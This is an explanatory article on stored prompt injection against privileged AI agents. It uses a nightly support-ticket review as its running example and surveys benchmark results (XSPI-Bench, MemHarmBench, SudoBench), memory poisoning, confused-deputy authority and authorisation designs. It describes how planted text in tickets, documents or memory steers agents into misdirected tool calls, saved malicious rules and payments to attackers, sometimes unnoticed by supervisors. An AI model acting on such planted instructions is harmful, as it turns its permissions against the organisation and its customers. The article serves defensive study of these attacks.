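# Prompt injection through stored records, and how it leads to code execution in privileged AI agents

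## Agents, tools and prompt injection: the background

Prompt injection through stored records is an attack on AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. An outsider writes text into a record that anyone may submit, such as a support ticket, a bug report or a log entry. When an organisation's agent later reads the record during routine work, the text changes what the agent does. The outsider needs no password and never deals with the agent directly. The harm depends mostly on what the agent has permission to do. In the worst case, the agent runs code chosen by the outsider on a machine inside the organisation.

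The attack does not rely on a bug in any one product. It exploits the way language-model agents in general put their input together.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query, an email sender or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most other agents follow the same steps.

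The software around the model, called the harness, first builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the working environment and the user's request. The model receives all this as a sequence of tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and generates more tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer, which ends the turn, or a request to run a named tool with given arguments. The model cannot execute anything itself, so the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

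In Codex, each prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so a tool's output stays in the model's input for the following steps, at least until the harness condenses a conversation that has grown too long. The model chooses its next tool call based on everything in that input, including retrieved text. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from letting retrieved text determine its next action, as when it reads an error message and then opens the file named in it.

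Developers once had to write a separate connection for every data source they wanted a model to use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaced many of these with a common standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how a developer puts data behind an MCP server and an AI application connects to that server as a client. The application calls a tool by sending a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments. Adoption has been fast. The project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counted more than 950 servers in the directory for its Claude models. Connecting an agent to a company's ticket system is now a small job, and it probably gets less security review than a large one would.

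The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and calls for caution with them. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact. Bolin points out that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

### One stream, no enforced authority

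The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's support ticket deserve very different amounts of trust, but agents combine them into one token sequence, which the model processes with the same layers. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of injection detectors, concludes that models lack any hard architectural boundary between instructions and data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise writes that generative models "combine the data and instruction channels".

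Older software had this problem too. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a careless site pastes them into its own query. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the programmer sends the command and the user's value separately, and the database engine never interprets the value as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that no such cure is available for language models, because a model predicts the next token from all the text so far and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

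Every item in a Codex prompt carries a role, and the roles rank from system through developer and user down to assistant. According to Bolin, the role indicates how much weight the content should have. Model makers also train their models to respect such rankings, and NIST lists this training among the mitigations. The training makes higher-ranked text more likely to prevail but does not guarantee it, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* notes that models may fail to follow the intended order. The ranking is just another influence on the model's prediction, and no separate mechanism checks or enforces it.

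According to Chu's *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the usual ranking of whom an agent should listen to puts the developer first, then the operator who deploys the agent, then the user, and last the environment, meaning whatever the tools return. But tool output typically enters the prompt without any explicit mark of how far to trust it, and most agents in effect treat it as reliable. Chu calls this failure "principal trust inversion" and traces every surveyed attack on the tool layer to it. One person sorted the survey's 116 papers, so the way they were sorted may partly explain why every attack fits. Still, NIST and the National Cyber Security Centre reached matching diagnoses by other routes.

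### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. It means text that makes an agent depart from its task, written by someone without authority over the agent. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation, usually to get around the developer's rules. One example is a customer who persuades a shop's chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions. The customer is allowed to ask the chatbot questions but has no authority over its rules.

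In indirect prompt injection, the injected text arrives in material the agent reads. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists web pages, documents, emails, retrieved records and tool responses as carriers. The attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the user who gave the agent its task.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. The team built a mock assistant on GPT-4 that could search, fetch web addresses, read and send email, look up an address book and keep notes. All its tools returned prepared content, so no real system was at risk. In one demonstration, an incoming email led the assistant to look up the user's contacts and forward the malicious message to them. The team also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read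 whatever page the user had open. Hidden text that they had placed in the page steered the chatbot, in one case into coaxing the user to give their real name. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but similar prompts worked when they came from a page.

These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure success rates, and some worked poorly. Injections aimed at the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot were much less effective inside larger applications. GPT-4 was later found vulnerable 24% of the time on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 test cases, according to *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026). The models in those early tests are long out of date, and their failure rates are a poor guide to those of today's models. However, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*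 (2026) still identifies the same root cause, a context that mixes instructions and data with no enforced boundary.

A more recent experiment shows how little access an attacker needs. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 acted as a personal assistant that recommended one of several options to simulated users. The attacker could write only the content attached to its own option. It could not see the user's private information, change the public facts about any option or give the agent new permissions. Compared with neutral content, the attacker's text raised the rate at which simulated users accepted its option by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. Real people might be harder to persuade, but the assistant plainly took direction from a party that was only allowed to describe its own option. Wang and colleagues note that permission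 to publish content does not include authority to direct the agent that reads it.

The planted text can do harm without changing the agent's whole task. *The Claws in Plain Sight* observes that it can alter which tool the model selects, what arguments the model supplies, or how the model interprets the results of earlier calls. The text doesn't have to look like an order, since a false statement in the right place may be enough. However, planted text often has no effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, because a model can process a malicious instruction and carry on with its proper work. Counting poisoned tickets therefore doesn't show how many agents were hijacked.

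### Privilege, trust boundaries and code execution

Whether a successful injection matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do, which computer security describes in terms of privileges. A privilege is a right to use something that is otherwise off limits, or "an otherwise restricted object, state, or resource" in NIST's glossary entry *privilege*. Permission to read the customer table and permission to run commands on a server are both privileges.

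A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the border between the public internet and a private network as an example, and advises that data crossing it may need validation. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the typical mistake, in which a program mixes trusted and untrusted data in one structure and programmers lose track of which is which. MITRE drafted the entry in 2006 with ordinary web applications in mind, but it also fits an agent's prompt well, because the prompt can hold both trusted instructions and untrusted data.

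Remote code execution (RCE) means that an outsider causes code of their choice to run on a machine they have no right to use. Greshake and colleagues wrote that retrieved prompts can act as "arbitrary code", meaning that text can program a model much as software programs a computer. The analogy is a good one, but a model that follows a stranger's text has not yet run any code on anyone's machine. RCE in the ordinary sense also requires a tool that turns the model's output into running code.

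### A nightly ticket review

Suppose a company has a public web form for support requests. Anyone can submit a request without an account, and the form saves it as a new row in a database table. Every night a scheduled job starts an agent that reads the new tickets, sorts them by urgency, writes a summary for the staff and investigates those that seem to report real faults. For this work the company has given the agent a shell on one of its servers and a database account that can also reach the customer records. This is a review workflow, a routine in which an agent reads submitted records to sort, summarise, diagnose or resolve them. The agent that does it is the reading agent.

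One night the table holds forty new tickets. Thirty-nine describe ordinary problems, and one contains text planted by someone who guessed that an agent would read it. The text is worded to look like a note from the company's engineers on how to handle the case. The harness builds the prompt, the model requests a database query for the new rows, and the harness runs the query and appends the result to the prompt. All forty tickets arrive through the same tool in the same format, and the model generates its next tool call from the entire prompt, including the planted text.

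If the company saves tickets with parameterised queries, no ticket can act as a database command, and the trust boundary between the public and the database holds. But hours later, the same text crosses another trust boundary when the query result is added to the agent's prompt. Prompts have no equivalent of parameterised queries to prevent the text from acting as an instruction.

David C describes a milder case, in which a candidate hides a line of text in a CV to win approval from a recruiter's scoring system. If the system can only score CVs, the recruiter ends up interviewing the wrong person. The ticket reviewer has a shell, so an injected instruction could lead it to run commands. David C's rule of thumb for such systems is to imagine the attacker with direct access to the agent's tools and ask what the worst result would be. The risk is greater because nobody is watching when the ticket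 reviewer runs. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues named automated pipelines with little oversight as likely targets.

The damage a planted ticket can do depends on whether its text can steer the agent, whose authority the agent then uses, and whether the attack can end in running code. The ticket's author could only add a row, but the agent can open the customer table. Security engineers call a program that someone tricks into lending its authority like this a confused deputy. The three factors can vary separately. An agent with no tools beyond the ticket table might follow the planted text exactly and produce nothing worse than a misleading summary. An agent with a shell could resist a thousand such tickets and still run an attacker's code if it fails once.

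## How text stored in a record becomes an instruction later

The planted ticket in the nightly review sat in a table for hours and had no effect until the agent's query returned it. This is an example of stored prompt injection, in which someone without authority over an agent gets text into persistent data, and the agent departs from its task when it reads that text in a later session. A session is one bounded run of the agent, whose working context disappears at the end.

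*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts a stored injection as complete only if the attacker's influence outlives the session in which it entered, returns to the model's input in a later session, and then changes an output or action towards a goal the attacker chose. By this standard, a ticket that the agent never opens, or reads and ignores, is not a completed injection. The attacker uses only interfaces that are open in normal use, and doesn't need to know what the later session will be about. The saved version may be worded differently from the original.

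"Stored" describes how long an injection's influence lasts, while "direct" and "indirect" describe how it arrives, so either kind can be stored. A user who gets a shared assistant to save a bad rule has made a direct stored injection. A planted ticket is an indirect stored injection because the company running the review did not write it.

In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, an agent takes in the attacker's text in one session and reads it back in another. A ticket form stores the text without passing it through an agent first. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) had already described this simpler arrangement, in which an attacker types malicious prompt fragments into a web application's ordinary input forms and a chatbot later reads them from the database. The definition covers both arrangements, since databases count as persistent state, but the difference greatly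 affects how often attacks succeed.

### Neighbouring attacks

In an injection within one session, the agent follows malicious text as soon as it reads it, for example on a web page, so the attacker depends on the agent visiting that page. In a stored injection, the text is already in data that the organisation keeps and its agents consult. The log of the harmful session may then begin with an innocent request, because the text may have entered through another system weeks earlier.

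Memory poisoning overlaps with stored injection. Many agents keep notes from earlier sessions and load or search them later. *MemPoison* (2026) defines persistent memory poisoning as placing malicious content in that memory through normal channels, with the harm occurring in a later turn. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that accepts a false claim in a malicious document that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights, and later gives her access to a database. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstrated attack on Microsoft's M365 Copilot that used text planted in a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarized the document as the user wanted, then asked whether the summary was helpful. Either answer caused it to save a malicious instruction that affected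 later conversations.

Memory poisoning is named after the store the attacker corrupts, which is the agent's memory, while stored injection covers the whole path from the text's entry to its effect. The Copilot case is therefore both, but a stored injection through a planted ticket can succeed without touching the agent's memory.

Research on poisoning a retrieval collection, the set of documents a system searches for passages to add to a prompt, often assumes that the attacker can already put text there. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) says that the well-known PoisonedRAG attack concerns a static knowledge base and assumes the poisoning has already happened. Xie and colleagues make a similar point about AgentPoison, which assumes privileged access to the store. In stored injection, how an outsider gets text into the store is also part of the problem.

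Unlike training data poisoning, stored injection doesn't change the model. The same model behaves normally when given a clean table, unless something has already copied the planted text elsewhere. Training data poisoning affects everyone who uses the model, and the developer may have to retrain it.

### The older web attacks, and where the likeness fails

Web developers have dealt with delayed attacks for more than twenty years. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker submits a comment containing a script, the site saves it, and the script runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. In second-order SQL injection, an application safely saves a value, but another part later pastes it into a database command.

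*Second-order Code Injection Attacks* (Ollmann, 2004) sorts these attacks into four classes, two of which closely resemble review workflows. One targets administrators. The attacker puts code into a field that the web server logs, such as the visitor's browser name, and the code runs when an administrator opens the site's statistics page. The other targets help-desk staff, who open customer records in an internal tool. Developers often checked those fields only lightly because they expected only the customer to see them. To speed up the attack, an attacker could phone the support line and ask someone to look at the record.

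Ollmann warned that data marked safe for one application may not be safe for another. A ticket, for example, can be harmless to the database but harmful to the agent that reads it. He rated delayed attacks as less likely than immediate ones, because the attacker cannot see what the attack is doing and may wait weeks for a result, but as more damaging, because the victims include administrators. Delayed attacks were also hard to test for, because scanners checked only the immediate response to a test string, which revealed nothing. Ollmann recommended putting a unique identifier in every test string and running a service that listened for it over hours or weeks. Testers could do much the same for a ticket pipeline today by submitting harmless tickets with unique identifiers.

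Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but it can't be fixed the same way. *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) gave the first formal definition of SQL command injection, based on grammar. A parser can break any valid database command into a tree. Under the definition, a user's input counts as data if it fills one complete branch of an approved type, such as a single number or name, and as an attack if it extends beyond that branch and so changes the command's structure.

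Su and Wassermann used this definition to build a defence called SQLCHECK. The tool put markers around each piece of input, whatever its source, and kept them in place as the program built the query. It then parsed the finished query with a grammar that allowed marked text only in approved positions, and blocked any query that failed. On real web applications, it missed no attacks, blocked no legitimate queries, and added about three milliseconds per query.

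The method could also handle applications that store commands on purpose. The bug tracker Bugzilla, for example, lets people save search conditions, so a ban on stored query fragments would break it. A developer could instead permit saved conditions but forbid saved commands that delete tables, because the grammar distinguishes them.

Prompts have no counterpart to parameterised queries, the standard fix for SQL injection. Escaping, a weaker measure, rewrites special characters so that the database reads them as ordinary text, but a sentence in a ticket needs no special characters to act as an instruction. A developer can wrap the ticket in tags, and David C accepts that this makes injection harder, but the model can still follow a sentence inside them. He groups cross-site scripting and buffer overflows (a flaw in how programs handle computer memory) with SQL injection rather than prompt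 injection, because in all three the machine processes instructions and data differently and a fix can enforce that difference.

### Four stages and a formula

Xie and colleagues divide a stored injection into four stages. First, the outsider's text enters the system (injection). Some saved state then keeps the text, or something derived from it, after the session ends (persistence). The software running a later session puts that state into the model's input (incorporation), and the model's answer or tool call then shifts towards the attacker's goal (activation).

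Stored text can affect a model only after the system loads it into the model's context. Some systems load certain saved files at the start of every session. Others load saved material only if the agent searches its memory, opens the right file or calls the right tool, so an attack can fail, even with no defense in place, because the agent never retrieves the text.

Every attempt starts with an injection, so only the other three stages need rates. Let N be the number of attempts, W the number in which the text gets saved, I the number in which it then reaches a later prompt, and A the number in which it finally works. The overall success rate is then

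A/N = W/N × I/W × A/I

or, in words, end-to-end success = write rate × incorporation rate × activation rate. Each rate counts only the attempts that survived the stage before. For the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in an online-shopping setting, the measured rates were 97.5%, 98.7% and 68.8%, and 0.975 × 0.987 × 0.688 = 0.662. About two attempts in three succeeded, and nearly all the failures came at the last stage.

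### What XSPI-Bench found

That row comes from XSPI-Bench, which Xie and colleagues built to measure the stages separately. The benchmark has 486 cases across e-commerce, travel and finance. The test agent resembles OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and has a persistent memory, a file workspace and 14 tools, including email and file management. In each case, the agent first receives the attacker's request and may save something. The experimenters then end the session, discard the conversation but keep the saved state, and start a new session with a clean request from the victim. They ran each case three times and used a language model to judge outcomes that fixed rules could not settle. Human checkers agreed with that judge in over 98% of sampled cases.

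The rates below are percentages, averaged over the three runs.

| Domain | Model | Write | Incorporation | Activation | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce | GLM-5.1 | 37.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 34.6 |
| | GPT-5 mini | 68.4 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 50.9 |
| | MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7 | 77.4 | 62.1 | 44.9 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3 | 74.4 | 39.6 | 28.4 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5 | 98.7 | 68.8 | 66.2 |
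| Travel | GLM-5.1 | 56.8 | 95.8 | 88.7 | 48.1 |
| | GPT-5 mini | 68.8 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 48.8 |
| | MiniMax-M2.7 | 90.1 | 78.1 | 63.2 | 44.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 85.0 | 69.1 | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5 | 97.5 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| Finance | GLM-5.1 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 77.8 | 38.7 |
| | GPT-5 mini | 68.2 | 97.0 | 63.2 | 41.9 |
| | MiniMax-M2.7 | 64.2 | 77.3 | 62.3 | 30.9 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 89.2 | 71.2 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
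| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.8 | 98.7 | 75.4 | 73.6 |
| All | Average | 77.4 | 86.3 | 64.6 | 41.9 |

(Multiplying the three averages in the bottom row gives about 43%, not 41.9%, because an average of products differs from a product of averages.)

The domain made little difference, with average end-to-end rates of 45.0% in e-commerce, 40.4% in travel and 40.0% in finance. Results varied much more between models, which also failed at different stages. In e-commerce, GLM-5.1 saved the attacker's text in barely a third of attempts, but followed it every time it was retrieved. Llama-3.1-8B saved the text in almost every attempt but followed it much less often. This may reflect limited ability more than caution, since it is a small model from 2024 and may lose track of earlier text.

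Success depended most on the attacker's objective. Attempts to change what the agent took to be fact succeeded 73.6% of the time on average, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change its actions and 6.8% for attempts to bias its choice between options. Xie and colleagues attribute this to how much authority each objective requires. An agent readily accepts a new fact as background, but a planted preference has to displace its existing criteria. Of the activation failures, 52.7% happened because the agent kept those criteria.

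The action rate is the measure closest to code execution, but individual results vary widely around its average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took the attacker's action in 92.6% of e-commerce cases, while GPT-5 mini took it in none of the travel cases. Many of these objective-level rates are exact ninths, which suggests that each rate in a run is based on only about nine cases, so individual results deserve little weight. A success also means that the agent made a misdirected tool call, which may not run any code.

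The agent retrieved stored text every time when it was saved in a place that loads automatically, but only about half the time when the agent had to search for it. Of the failures to incorporate stored text, 79.4% occurred because the agent never searched.

Xie and colleagues also tested four guardrails, separate models that read text and flag suspected attacks. They ran each one on the attacker's original request and, in cases where the text was saved and then loaded in the later session, again on the saved text.

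| Share of attacks detected | PIGuard | Prompt-Guard-86M | Llama-Guard-3-8B | Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 14.8% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Later session | 36.2% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Even the best of them missed almost two thirds of the attacks that had already got through. Xie and colleagues blame a design that treats every interaction in isolation. Another reason is probably that a planted false fact need not contain anything that looks like a command. Meta designed Llama Guard to catch harmful content in conversations, not injections, so its result is less surprising than the others.

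### What changes when a form does the saving

XSPI-Bench tests agents that do their own saving, so the attacker has to persuade the agent to keep something for later. Explicit refusals made up 71.3% of the write failures. In a ticket system, the web form saves whatever is submitted, so the write rate should be close to 100%, apart from tickets that a spam filter catches. Incorporation should be nearly as certain, because a review queue exists so that something reads every new ticket. This would largely remove two of the three hurdles, but it is an inference from how ticket systems work, and XSPI-Bench did not test it.

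If both rates were 100%, end-to-end success would equal the activation rate, and the benchmark's average would rise from 41.9% to 64.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in e-commerce would rise only from 66.2% to 68.8%. GLM-5.1 would rise from 34.6% to 100%, since its resistance came almost entirely from refusing to save.

The activation rate in real ticket queues may well be lower, so those numbers are not a forecast. The cases that reached activation had already passed the agent's own judgement, so the most blatant attacks were mostly gone. In a ticket queue, the reading agent also sees the blatant attacks and can refuse them. An agent may also trust its own notes more than a stranger's ticket. None of the five models was a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

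Filing tickets is free, so an attacker can try many times, an advantage the benchmark doesn't measure. If each ticket had an independent 2% chance of working, at least one of fifty would succeed about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that ignores a text once will probably ignore it again, but the attacker can vary the wording.

If the agent that reads a ticket has its own memory, it may copy the planted text there, and deleting the ticket then removes only the original. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do after the original is removed. Its 288 cases ran on OpenClaw and on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one case, an imported note tells the agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The experimenters remove the note, and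 a later session asks for a routine summary. Where the agent had kept such a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later sessions, depending on the configuration. In 55.71% of these sessions, on average, the agent also finished the legitimate task and showed no odd behaviour, so a supervisor checking for failed jobs would have noticed nothing.

In the first session of the main MemHarmBench tests, the agent was explicitly asked to adopt a workflow convention, which made saving more likely than it would be in ordinary ticket review. In a smaller test, a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, was shown a web page once, with text telling it to remember a preference for one seller. It later favoured that seller in 42.5% of all trials, against 2.5% with a clean page. The effect of saved rules weakened only a little over time. After four unrelated sessions, Claude Code with GPT-5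 followed 60% of the rules it had initially kept, down from 70%. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) likewise found that poisoned memory can remain effective after many harmless interactions.

### Hard cases for the definition

Su and Wassermann could identify an attack by parsing the finished query, but nobody can identify a prompt injection from the text alone, because the same words may be an attack in one setting and not in another. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that tells the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. That sentence is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

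An agent may read a runbook, a saved set of steps for handling a known fault, in a later session and act on its commands without anything going wrong. An instruction in outside data is necessary for an injection but not sufficient. Siu and colleagues' definition of an indirect injection requires both that the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action fails to serve the authorised objective. In a similar case they discuss, a recipe from the web tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F. The recipe is not an injection under their definition, because baking serves the objective.

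Siu and colleagues' first condition needs care in a ticket system because they count logged-in users as authenticated sources. A customer who logs in before filing a ticket has proved who they are but has no authority over the company's reviewing agent. Taken literally, the condition could exclude that customer's planted ticket from the definition. A better test is whether the person who wrote the instruction has authority over the agent. This test also covers an attacker who edits the runbook, which the system trusts. Chang and colleagues include such cases in their taxonomy and point out that trusting a source doesn't authorise every instruction inside it.

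A security researcher's bug report may quote an attack word for word. If the agent only summarises the quotation or warns staff about it, no injection has taken place. MemHarmBench likewise doesn't count an attack as successful when the agent quotes, rejects or mentions the attacker's choice without adopting it. If the agent carries out the quoted text, it has followed an instruction that nobody with authority gave. This is an injection even though the person who filed the report meant no harm, and the attacker is the original author of the quoted text.

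Ordinary tickets are also hard to handle, because they are requests. If a customer asks for a copy of their own invoice, the company wants the agent to send it, but it doesn't want the agent to send that customer everyone's invoices. The task the company gives the agent determines which requests it may act on, so a vague task, such as resolving tickets, makes it hard to tell a legitimate request from an injection.

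In the last case, a summary preserves the effect of injected text without its wording. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a long conversation nears the model's limit and the harness replaces earlier turns with a summary. In all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the summary appeared where a security check looks for the user's latest request. In the paper's banking example, the agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay the attacker. A check that derives permissions from the user's request blocks the payment. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and the same check permits it because it treats the summary as the user's request.

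Compaction can happen mid-session, so this is strictly stored injection only when a later session loads the summary. The ticket reviewer's nightly report to staff could easily serve as that summary. If another agent reads the report the next morning, that agent will see a stranger's claim presented as a colleague's finding. The injection doesn't need to keep any of its original wording, and Xie and colleagues deliberately allow for that in their definition.

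The strongest models that Fei and colleagues tested as summarisers usually flagged planted instructions but rarely planted data. When a user had named one account for the rent and an attacker's notice gave another, permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed the attacker's account. Permissions derived from the summary allowed it in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and in 59% when another did.

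Fei and colleagues also proved that better reading can't solve this. Take any system that sees only text, with nothing to indicate who wrote which part. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from the attacker's imitation. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the texts containing legitimate records (P_L) differ statistically from those containing forged ones (P_A). It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. An attacker who copies the format and typical values of real records can push it to 0, and the system then accepts forgeries exactly as often as the real thing. An instruction addressed to the model usually stands out, because honest records seldom contain one. A false account number or a made-up diagnosis has an honest twin, and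 only information about who wrote it can separate the two.

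## Whose authority the reading agent uses

A support ticket has no permissions of its own. If text planted in a ticket leads to the theft of customer records, an account with permission to read those records must have run the query, and that account belongs to the agent or to whoever started it. An agent that uses its permissions on an attacker's behalf in this way is called a "confused deputy", a term from 1988.

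### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short paper about an accident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

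Hardy looks for the faulty code and finds none. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone added the licence. Checking file names inside the compiler would not have helped much, because customers had good reasons to name files in other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. He concludes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the customer and another from its licence, and no way to specify which one a given write relied on.

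Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use, before opening a file. If the program chose the customer's authority, the request for the billing file would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and other resources besides files needed protection. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify a resource and carry the right to use it. A customer would supply a capability for the output file instead of its name, so a customer without a capability for the billing file could not supply it as the output file.

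### The same mistake in a ticket queue

Suppose the planted text in the nightly ticket review leads the model to request another customer's record. The database checks the agent's account, which has permission, and returns the record. No access check fails, because the checks apply only to the agent's account and not to the ticket's author.

Having the agent switch between authorities, or "switch hats", would not fix this. Tymshare's customer ran the compiler, so the compiler could select the customer's authority. The ticket's author never starts the agent, so the agent has no such authority to select. The compiler's programmers also knew which lines wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could put the switch in the right place. A language model has no line of code that separates work for the company from work for a stranger. David C concludes that engineers can repair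 a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit the harm that confusion can cause. Capabilities help when the agent never receives a powerful one, since planted text can lead the model to use any capability it holds.

Siu and colleagues give a formal definition of the confused deputy for agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each made up of a party and a resource it may use. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for which

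(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them with its own permissions. The "user" is the authenticated person who started the task. A planted ticket falls outside this definition if an administrator starts the review, because the administrator is allowed to read the target and the first condition isn't met. To catch the attack, the comparison has to use the author of the text instead of the user.

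In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, in which untrusted content makes an agent act with a user's authority. They separate the record of who delegated authority to whom from the record of where each piece of content came from, and argue that a system should consult both before every tool call.

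### Three ways to assign an agent's rights

An agent can act as the user who invoked it. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, the documentation for the AI agents on a platform that many companies use for their IT tickets, describes this setting, called "dynamic user", as the default. It solves the salary problem, since employees can't get anything through the agent that they couldn't get alone. But the harm a planted ticket can do then depends on who runs the agent. If a junior clerk runs the review, the injected instructions can use only the clerk's rights, so an attacker can wait for an administrator to run it.

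Vendors offer ways to narrow the privileges an agent inherits from its user. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* describes a setting that limits an agent to the user's roles that are also on an approved list. Snowflake's *Agent identity* describes a similar limit for a data platform, where an administrator can restrict agent sessions to a subset of the user's privileges.

The second design gives the agent a service account, an identity of its own with fixed permissions. ServiceNow calls this an "AI user" and suggests it for work that needs more privileges than the invoking user has. The agent can do that work even when a user with lower privileges starts it, which is the same arrangement as Tymshare's licence. If an administrator limits the account to what a single job needs, it doesn't matter who opens the ticket, but an account with broad permissions can put them at the disposal of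 every ticket author. GitLab, a software development platform, combines the two designs in a "composite identity", a token owned by a service account that also identifies the human who started the agent. This makes actions easier to trace, but that human is not necessarily the person who wrote the text the agent followed.

Under the remaining design, the agent's rights depend on whose words it is reading. David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's ticket could then do only what the stranger could do, so the stranger would gain nothing by planting text in it.

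Following the rule strictly would prevent the ticket reviewer from diagnosing most faults, because that requires opening logs that no customer may see. An agent with forty tickets in its prompt would keep only the rights that all forty authors share. The harness would also have to track who wrote each piece of text, and summaries and copied notes tend to lose that information. A company that wants both safety and useful diagnosis therefore has to separate reading tickets from the work that needs privileges.

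### What agent software checks today

Common agent software does little to enforce any of these designs. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer restrict which tools or actions an agent can use, but by default none checks whether a call is allowed with the specific values the model supplies. A refund tool may therefore accept any well-formed amount and recipient. Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker, and LangChain's default code carried it out against a mock payment system. The model's output was scripted, so this tested only the framework. Developers can add the missing check, and Mellafe Zuvic supplies one.

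If the software doesn't check permissions, the model has to decide, often without the facts it needs. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three related agent systems and found that none passes the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user may do. OpenClaw omits these deliberately, because its security policy assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator. The same design becomes dangerous when a company uses it for a shared queue.

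The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios. Both halves of a pair contain the same request, which the agent should carry out in one half and refuse in the other. The halves differ only in a fact about authority, such as whether a document's author is a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. A model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right. Without the authority information, the model receives the same input for both halves, so it can pass only by chance. In that condition, ten frontier models passed 5.8% of the pairs and carried out the request in both halves of 55%.

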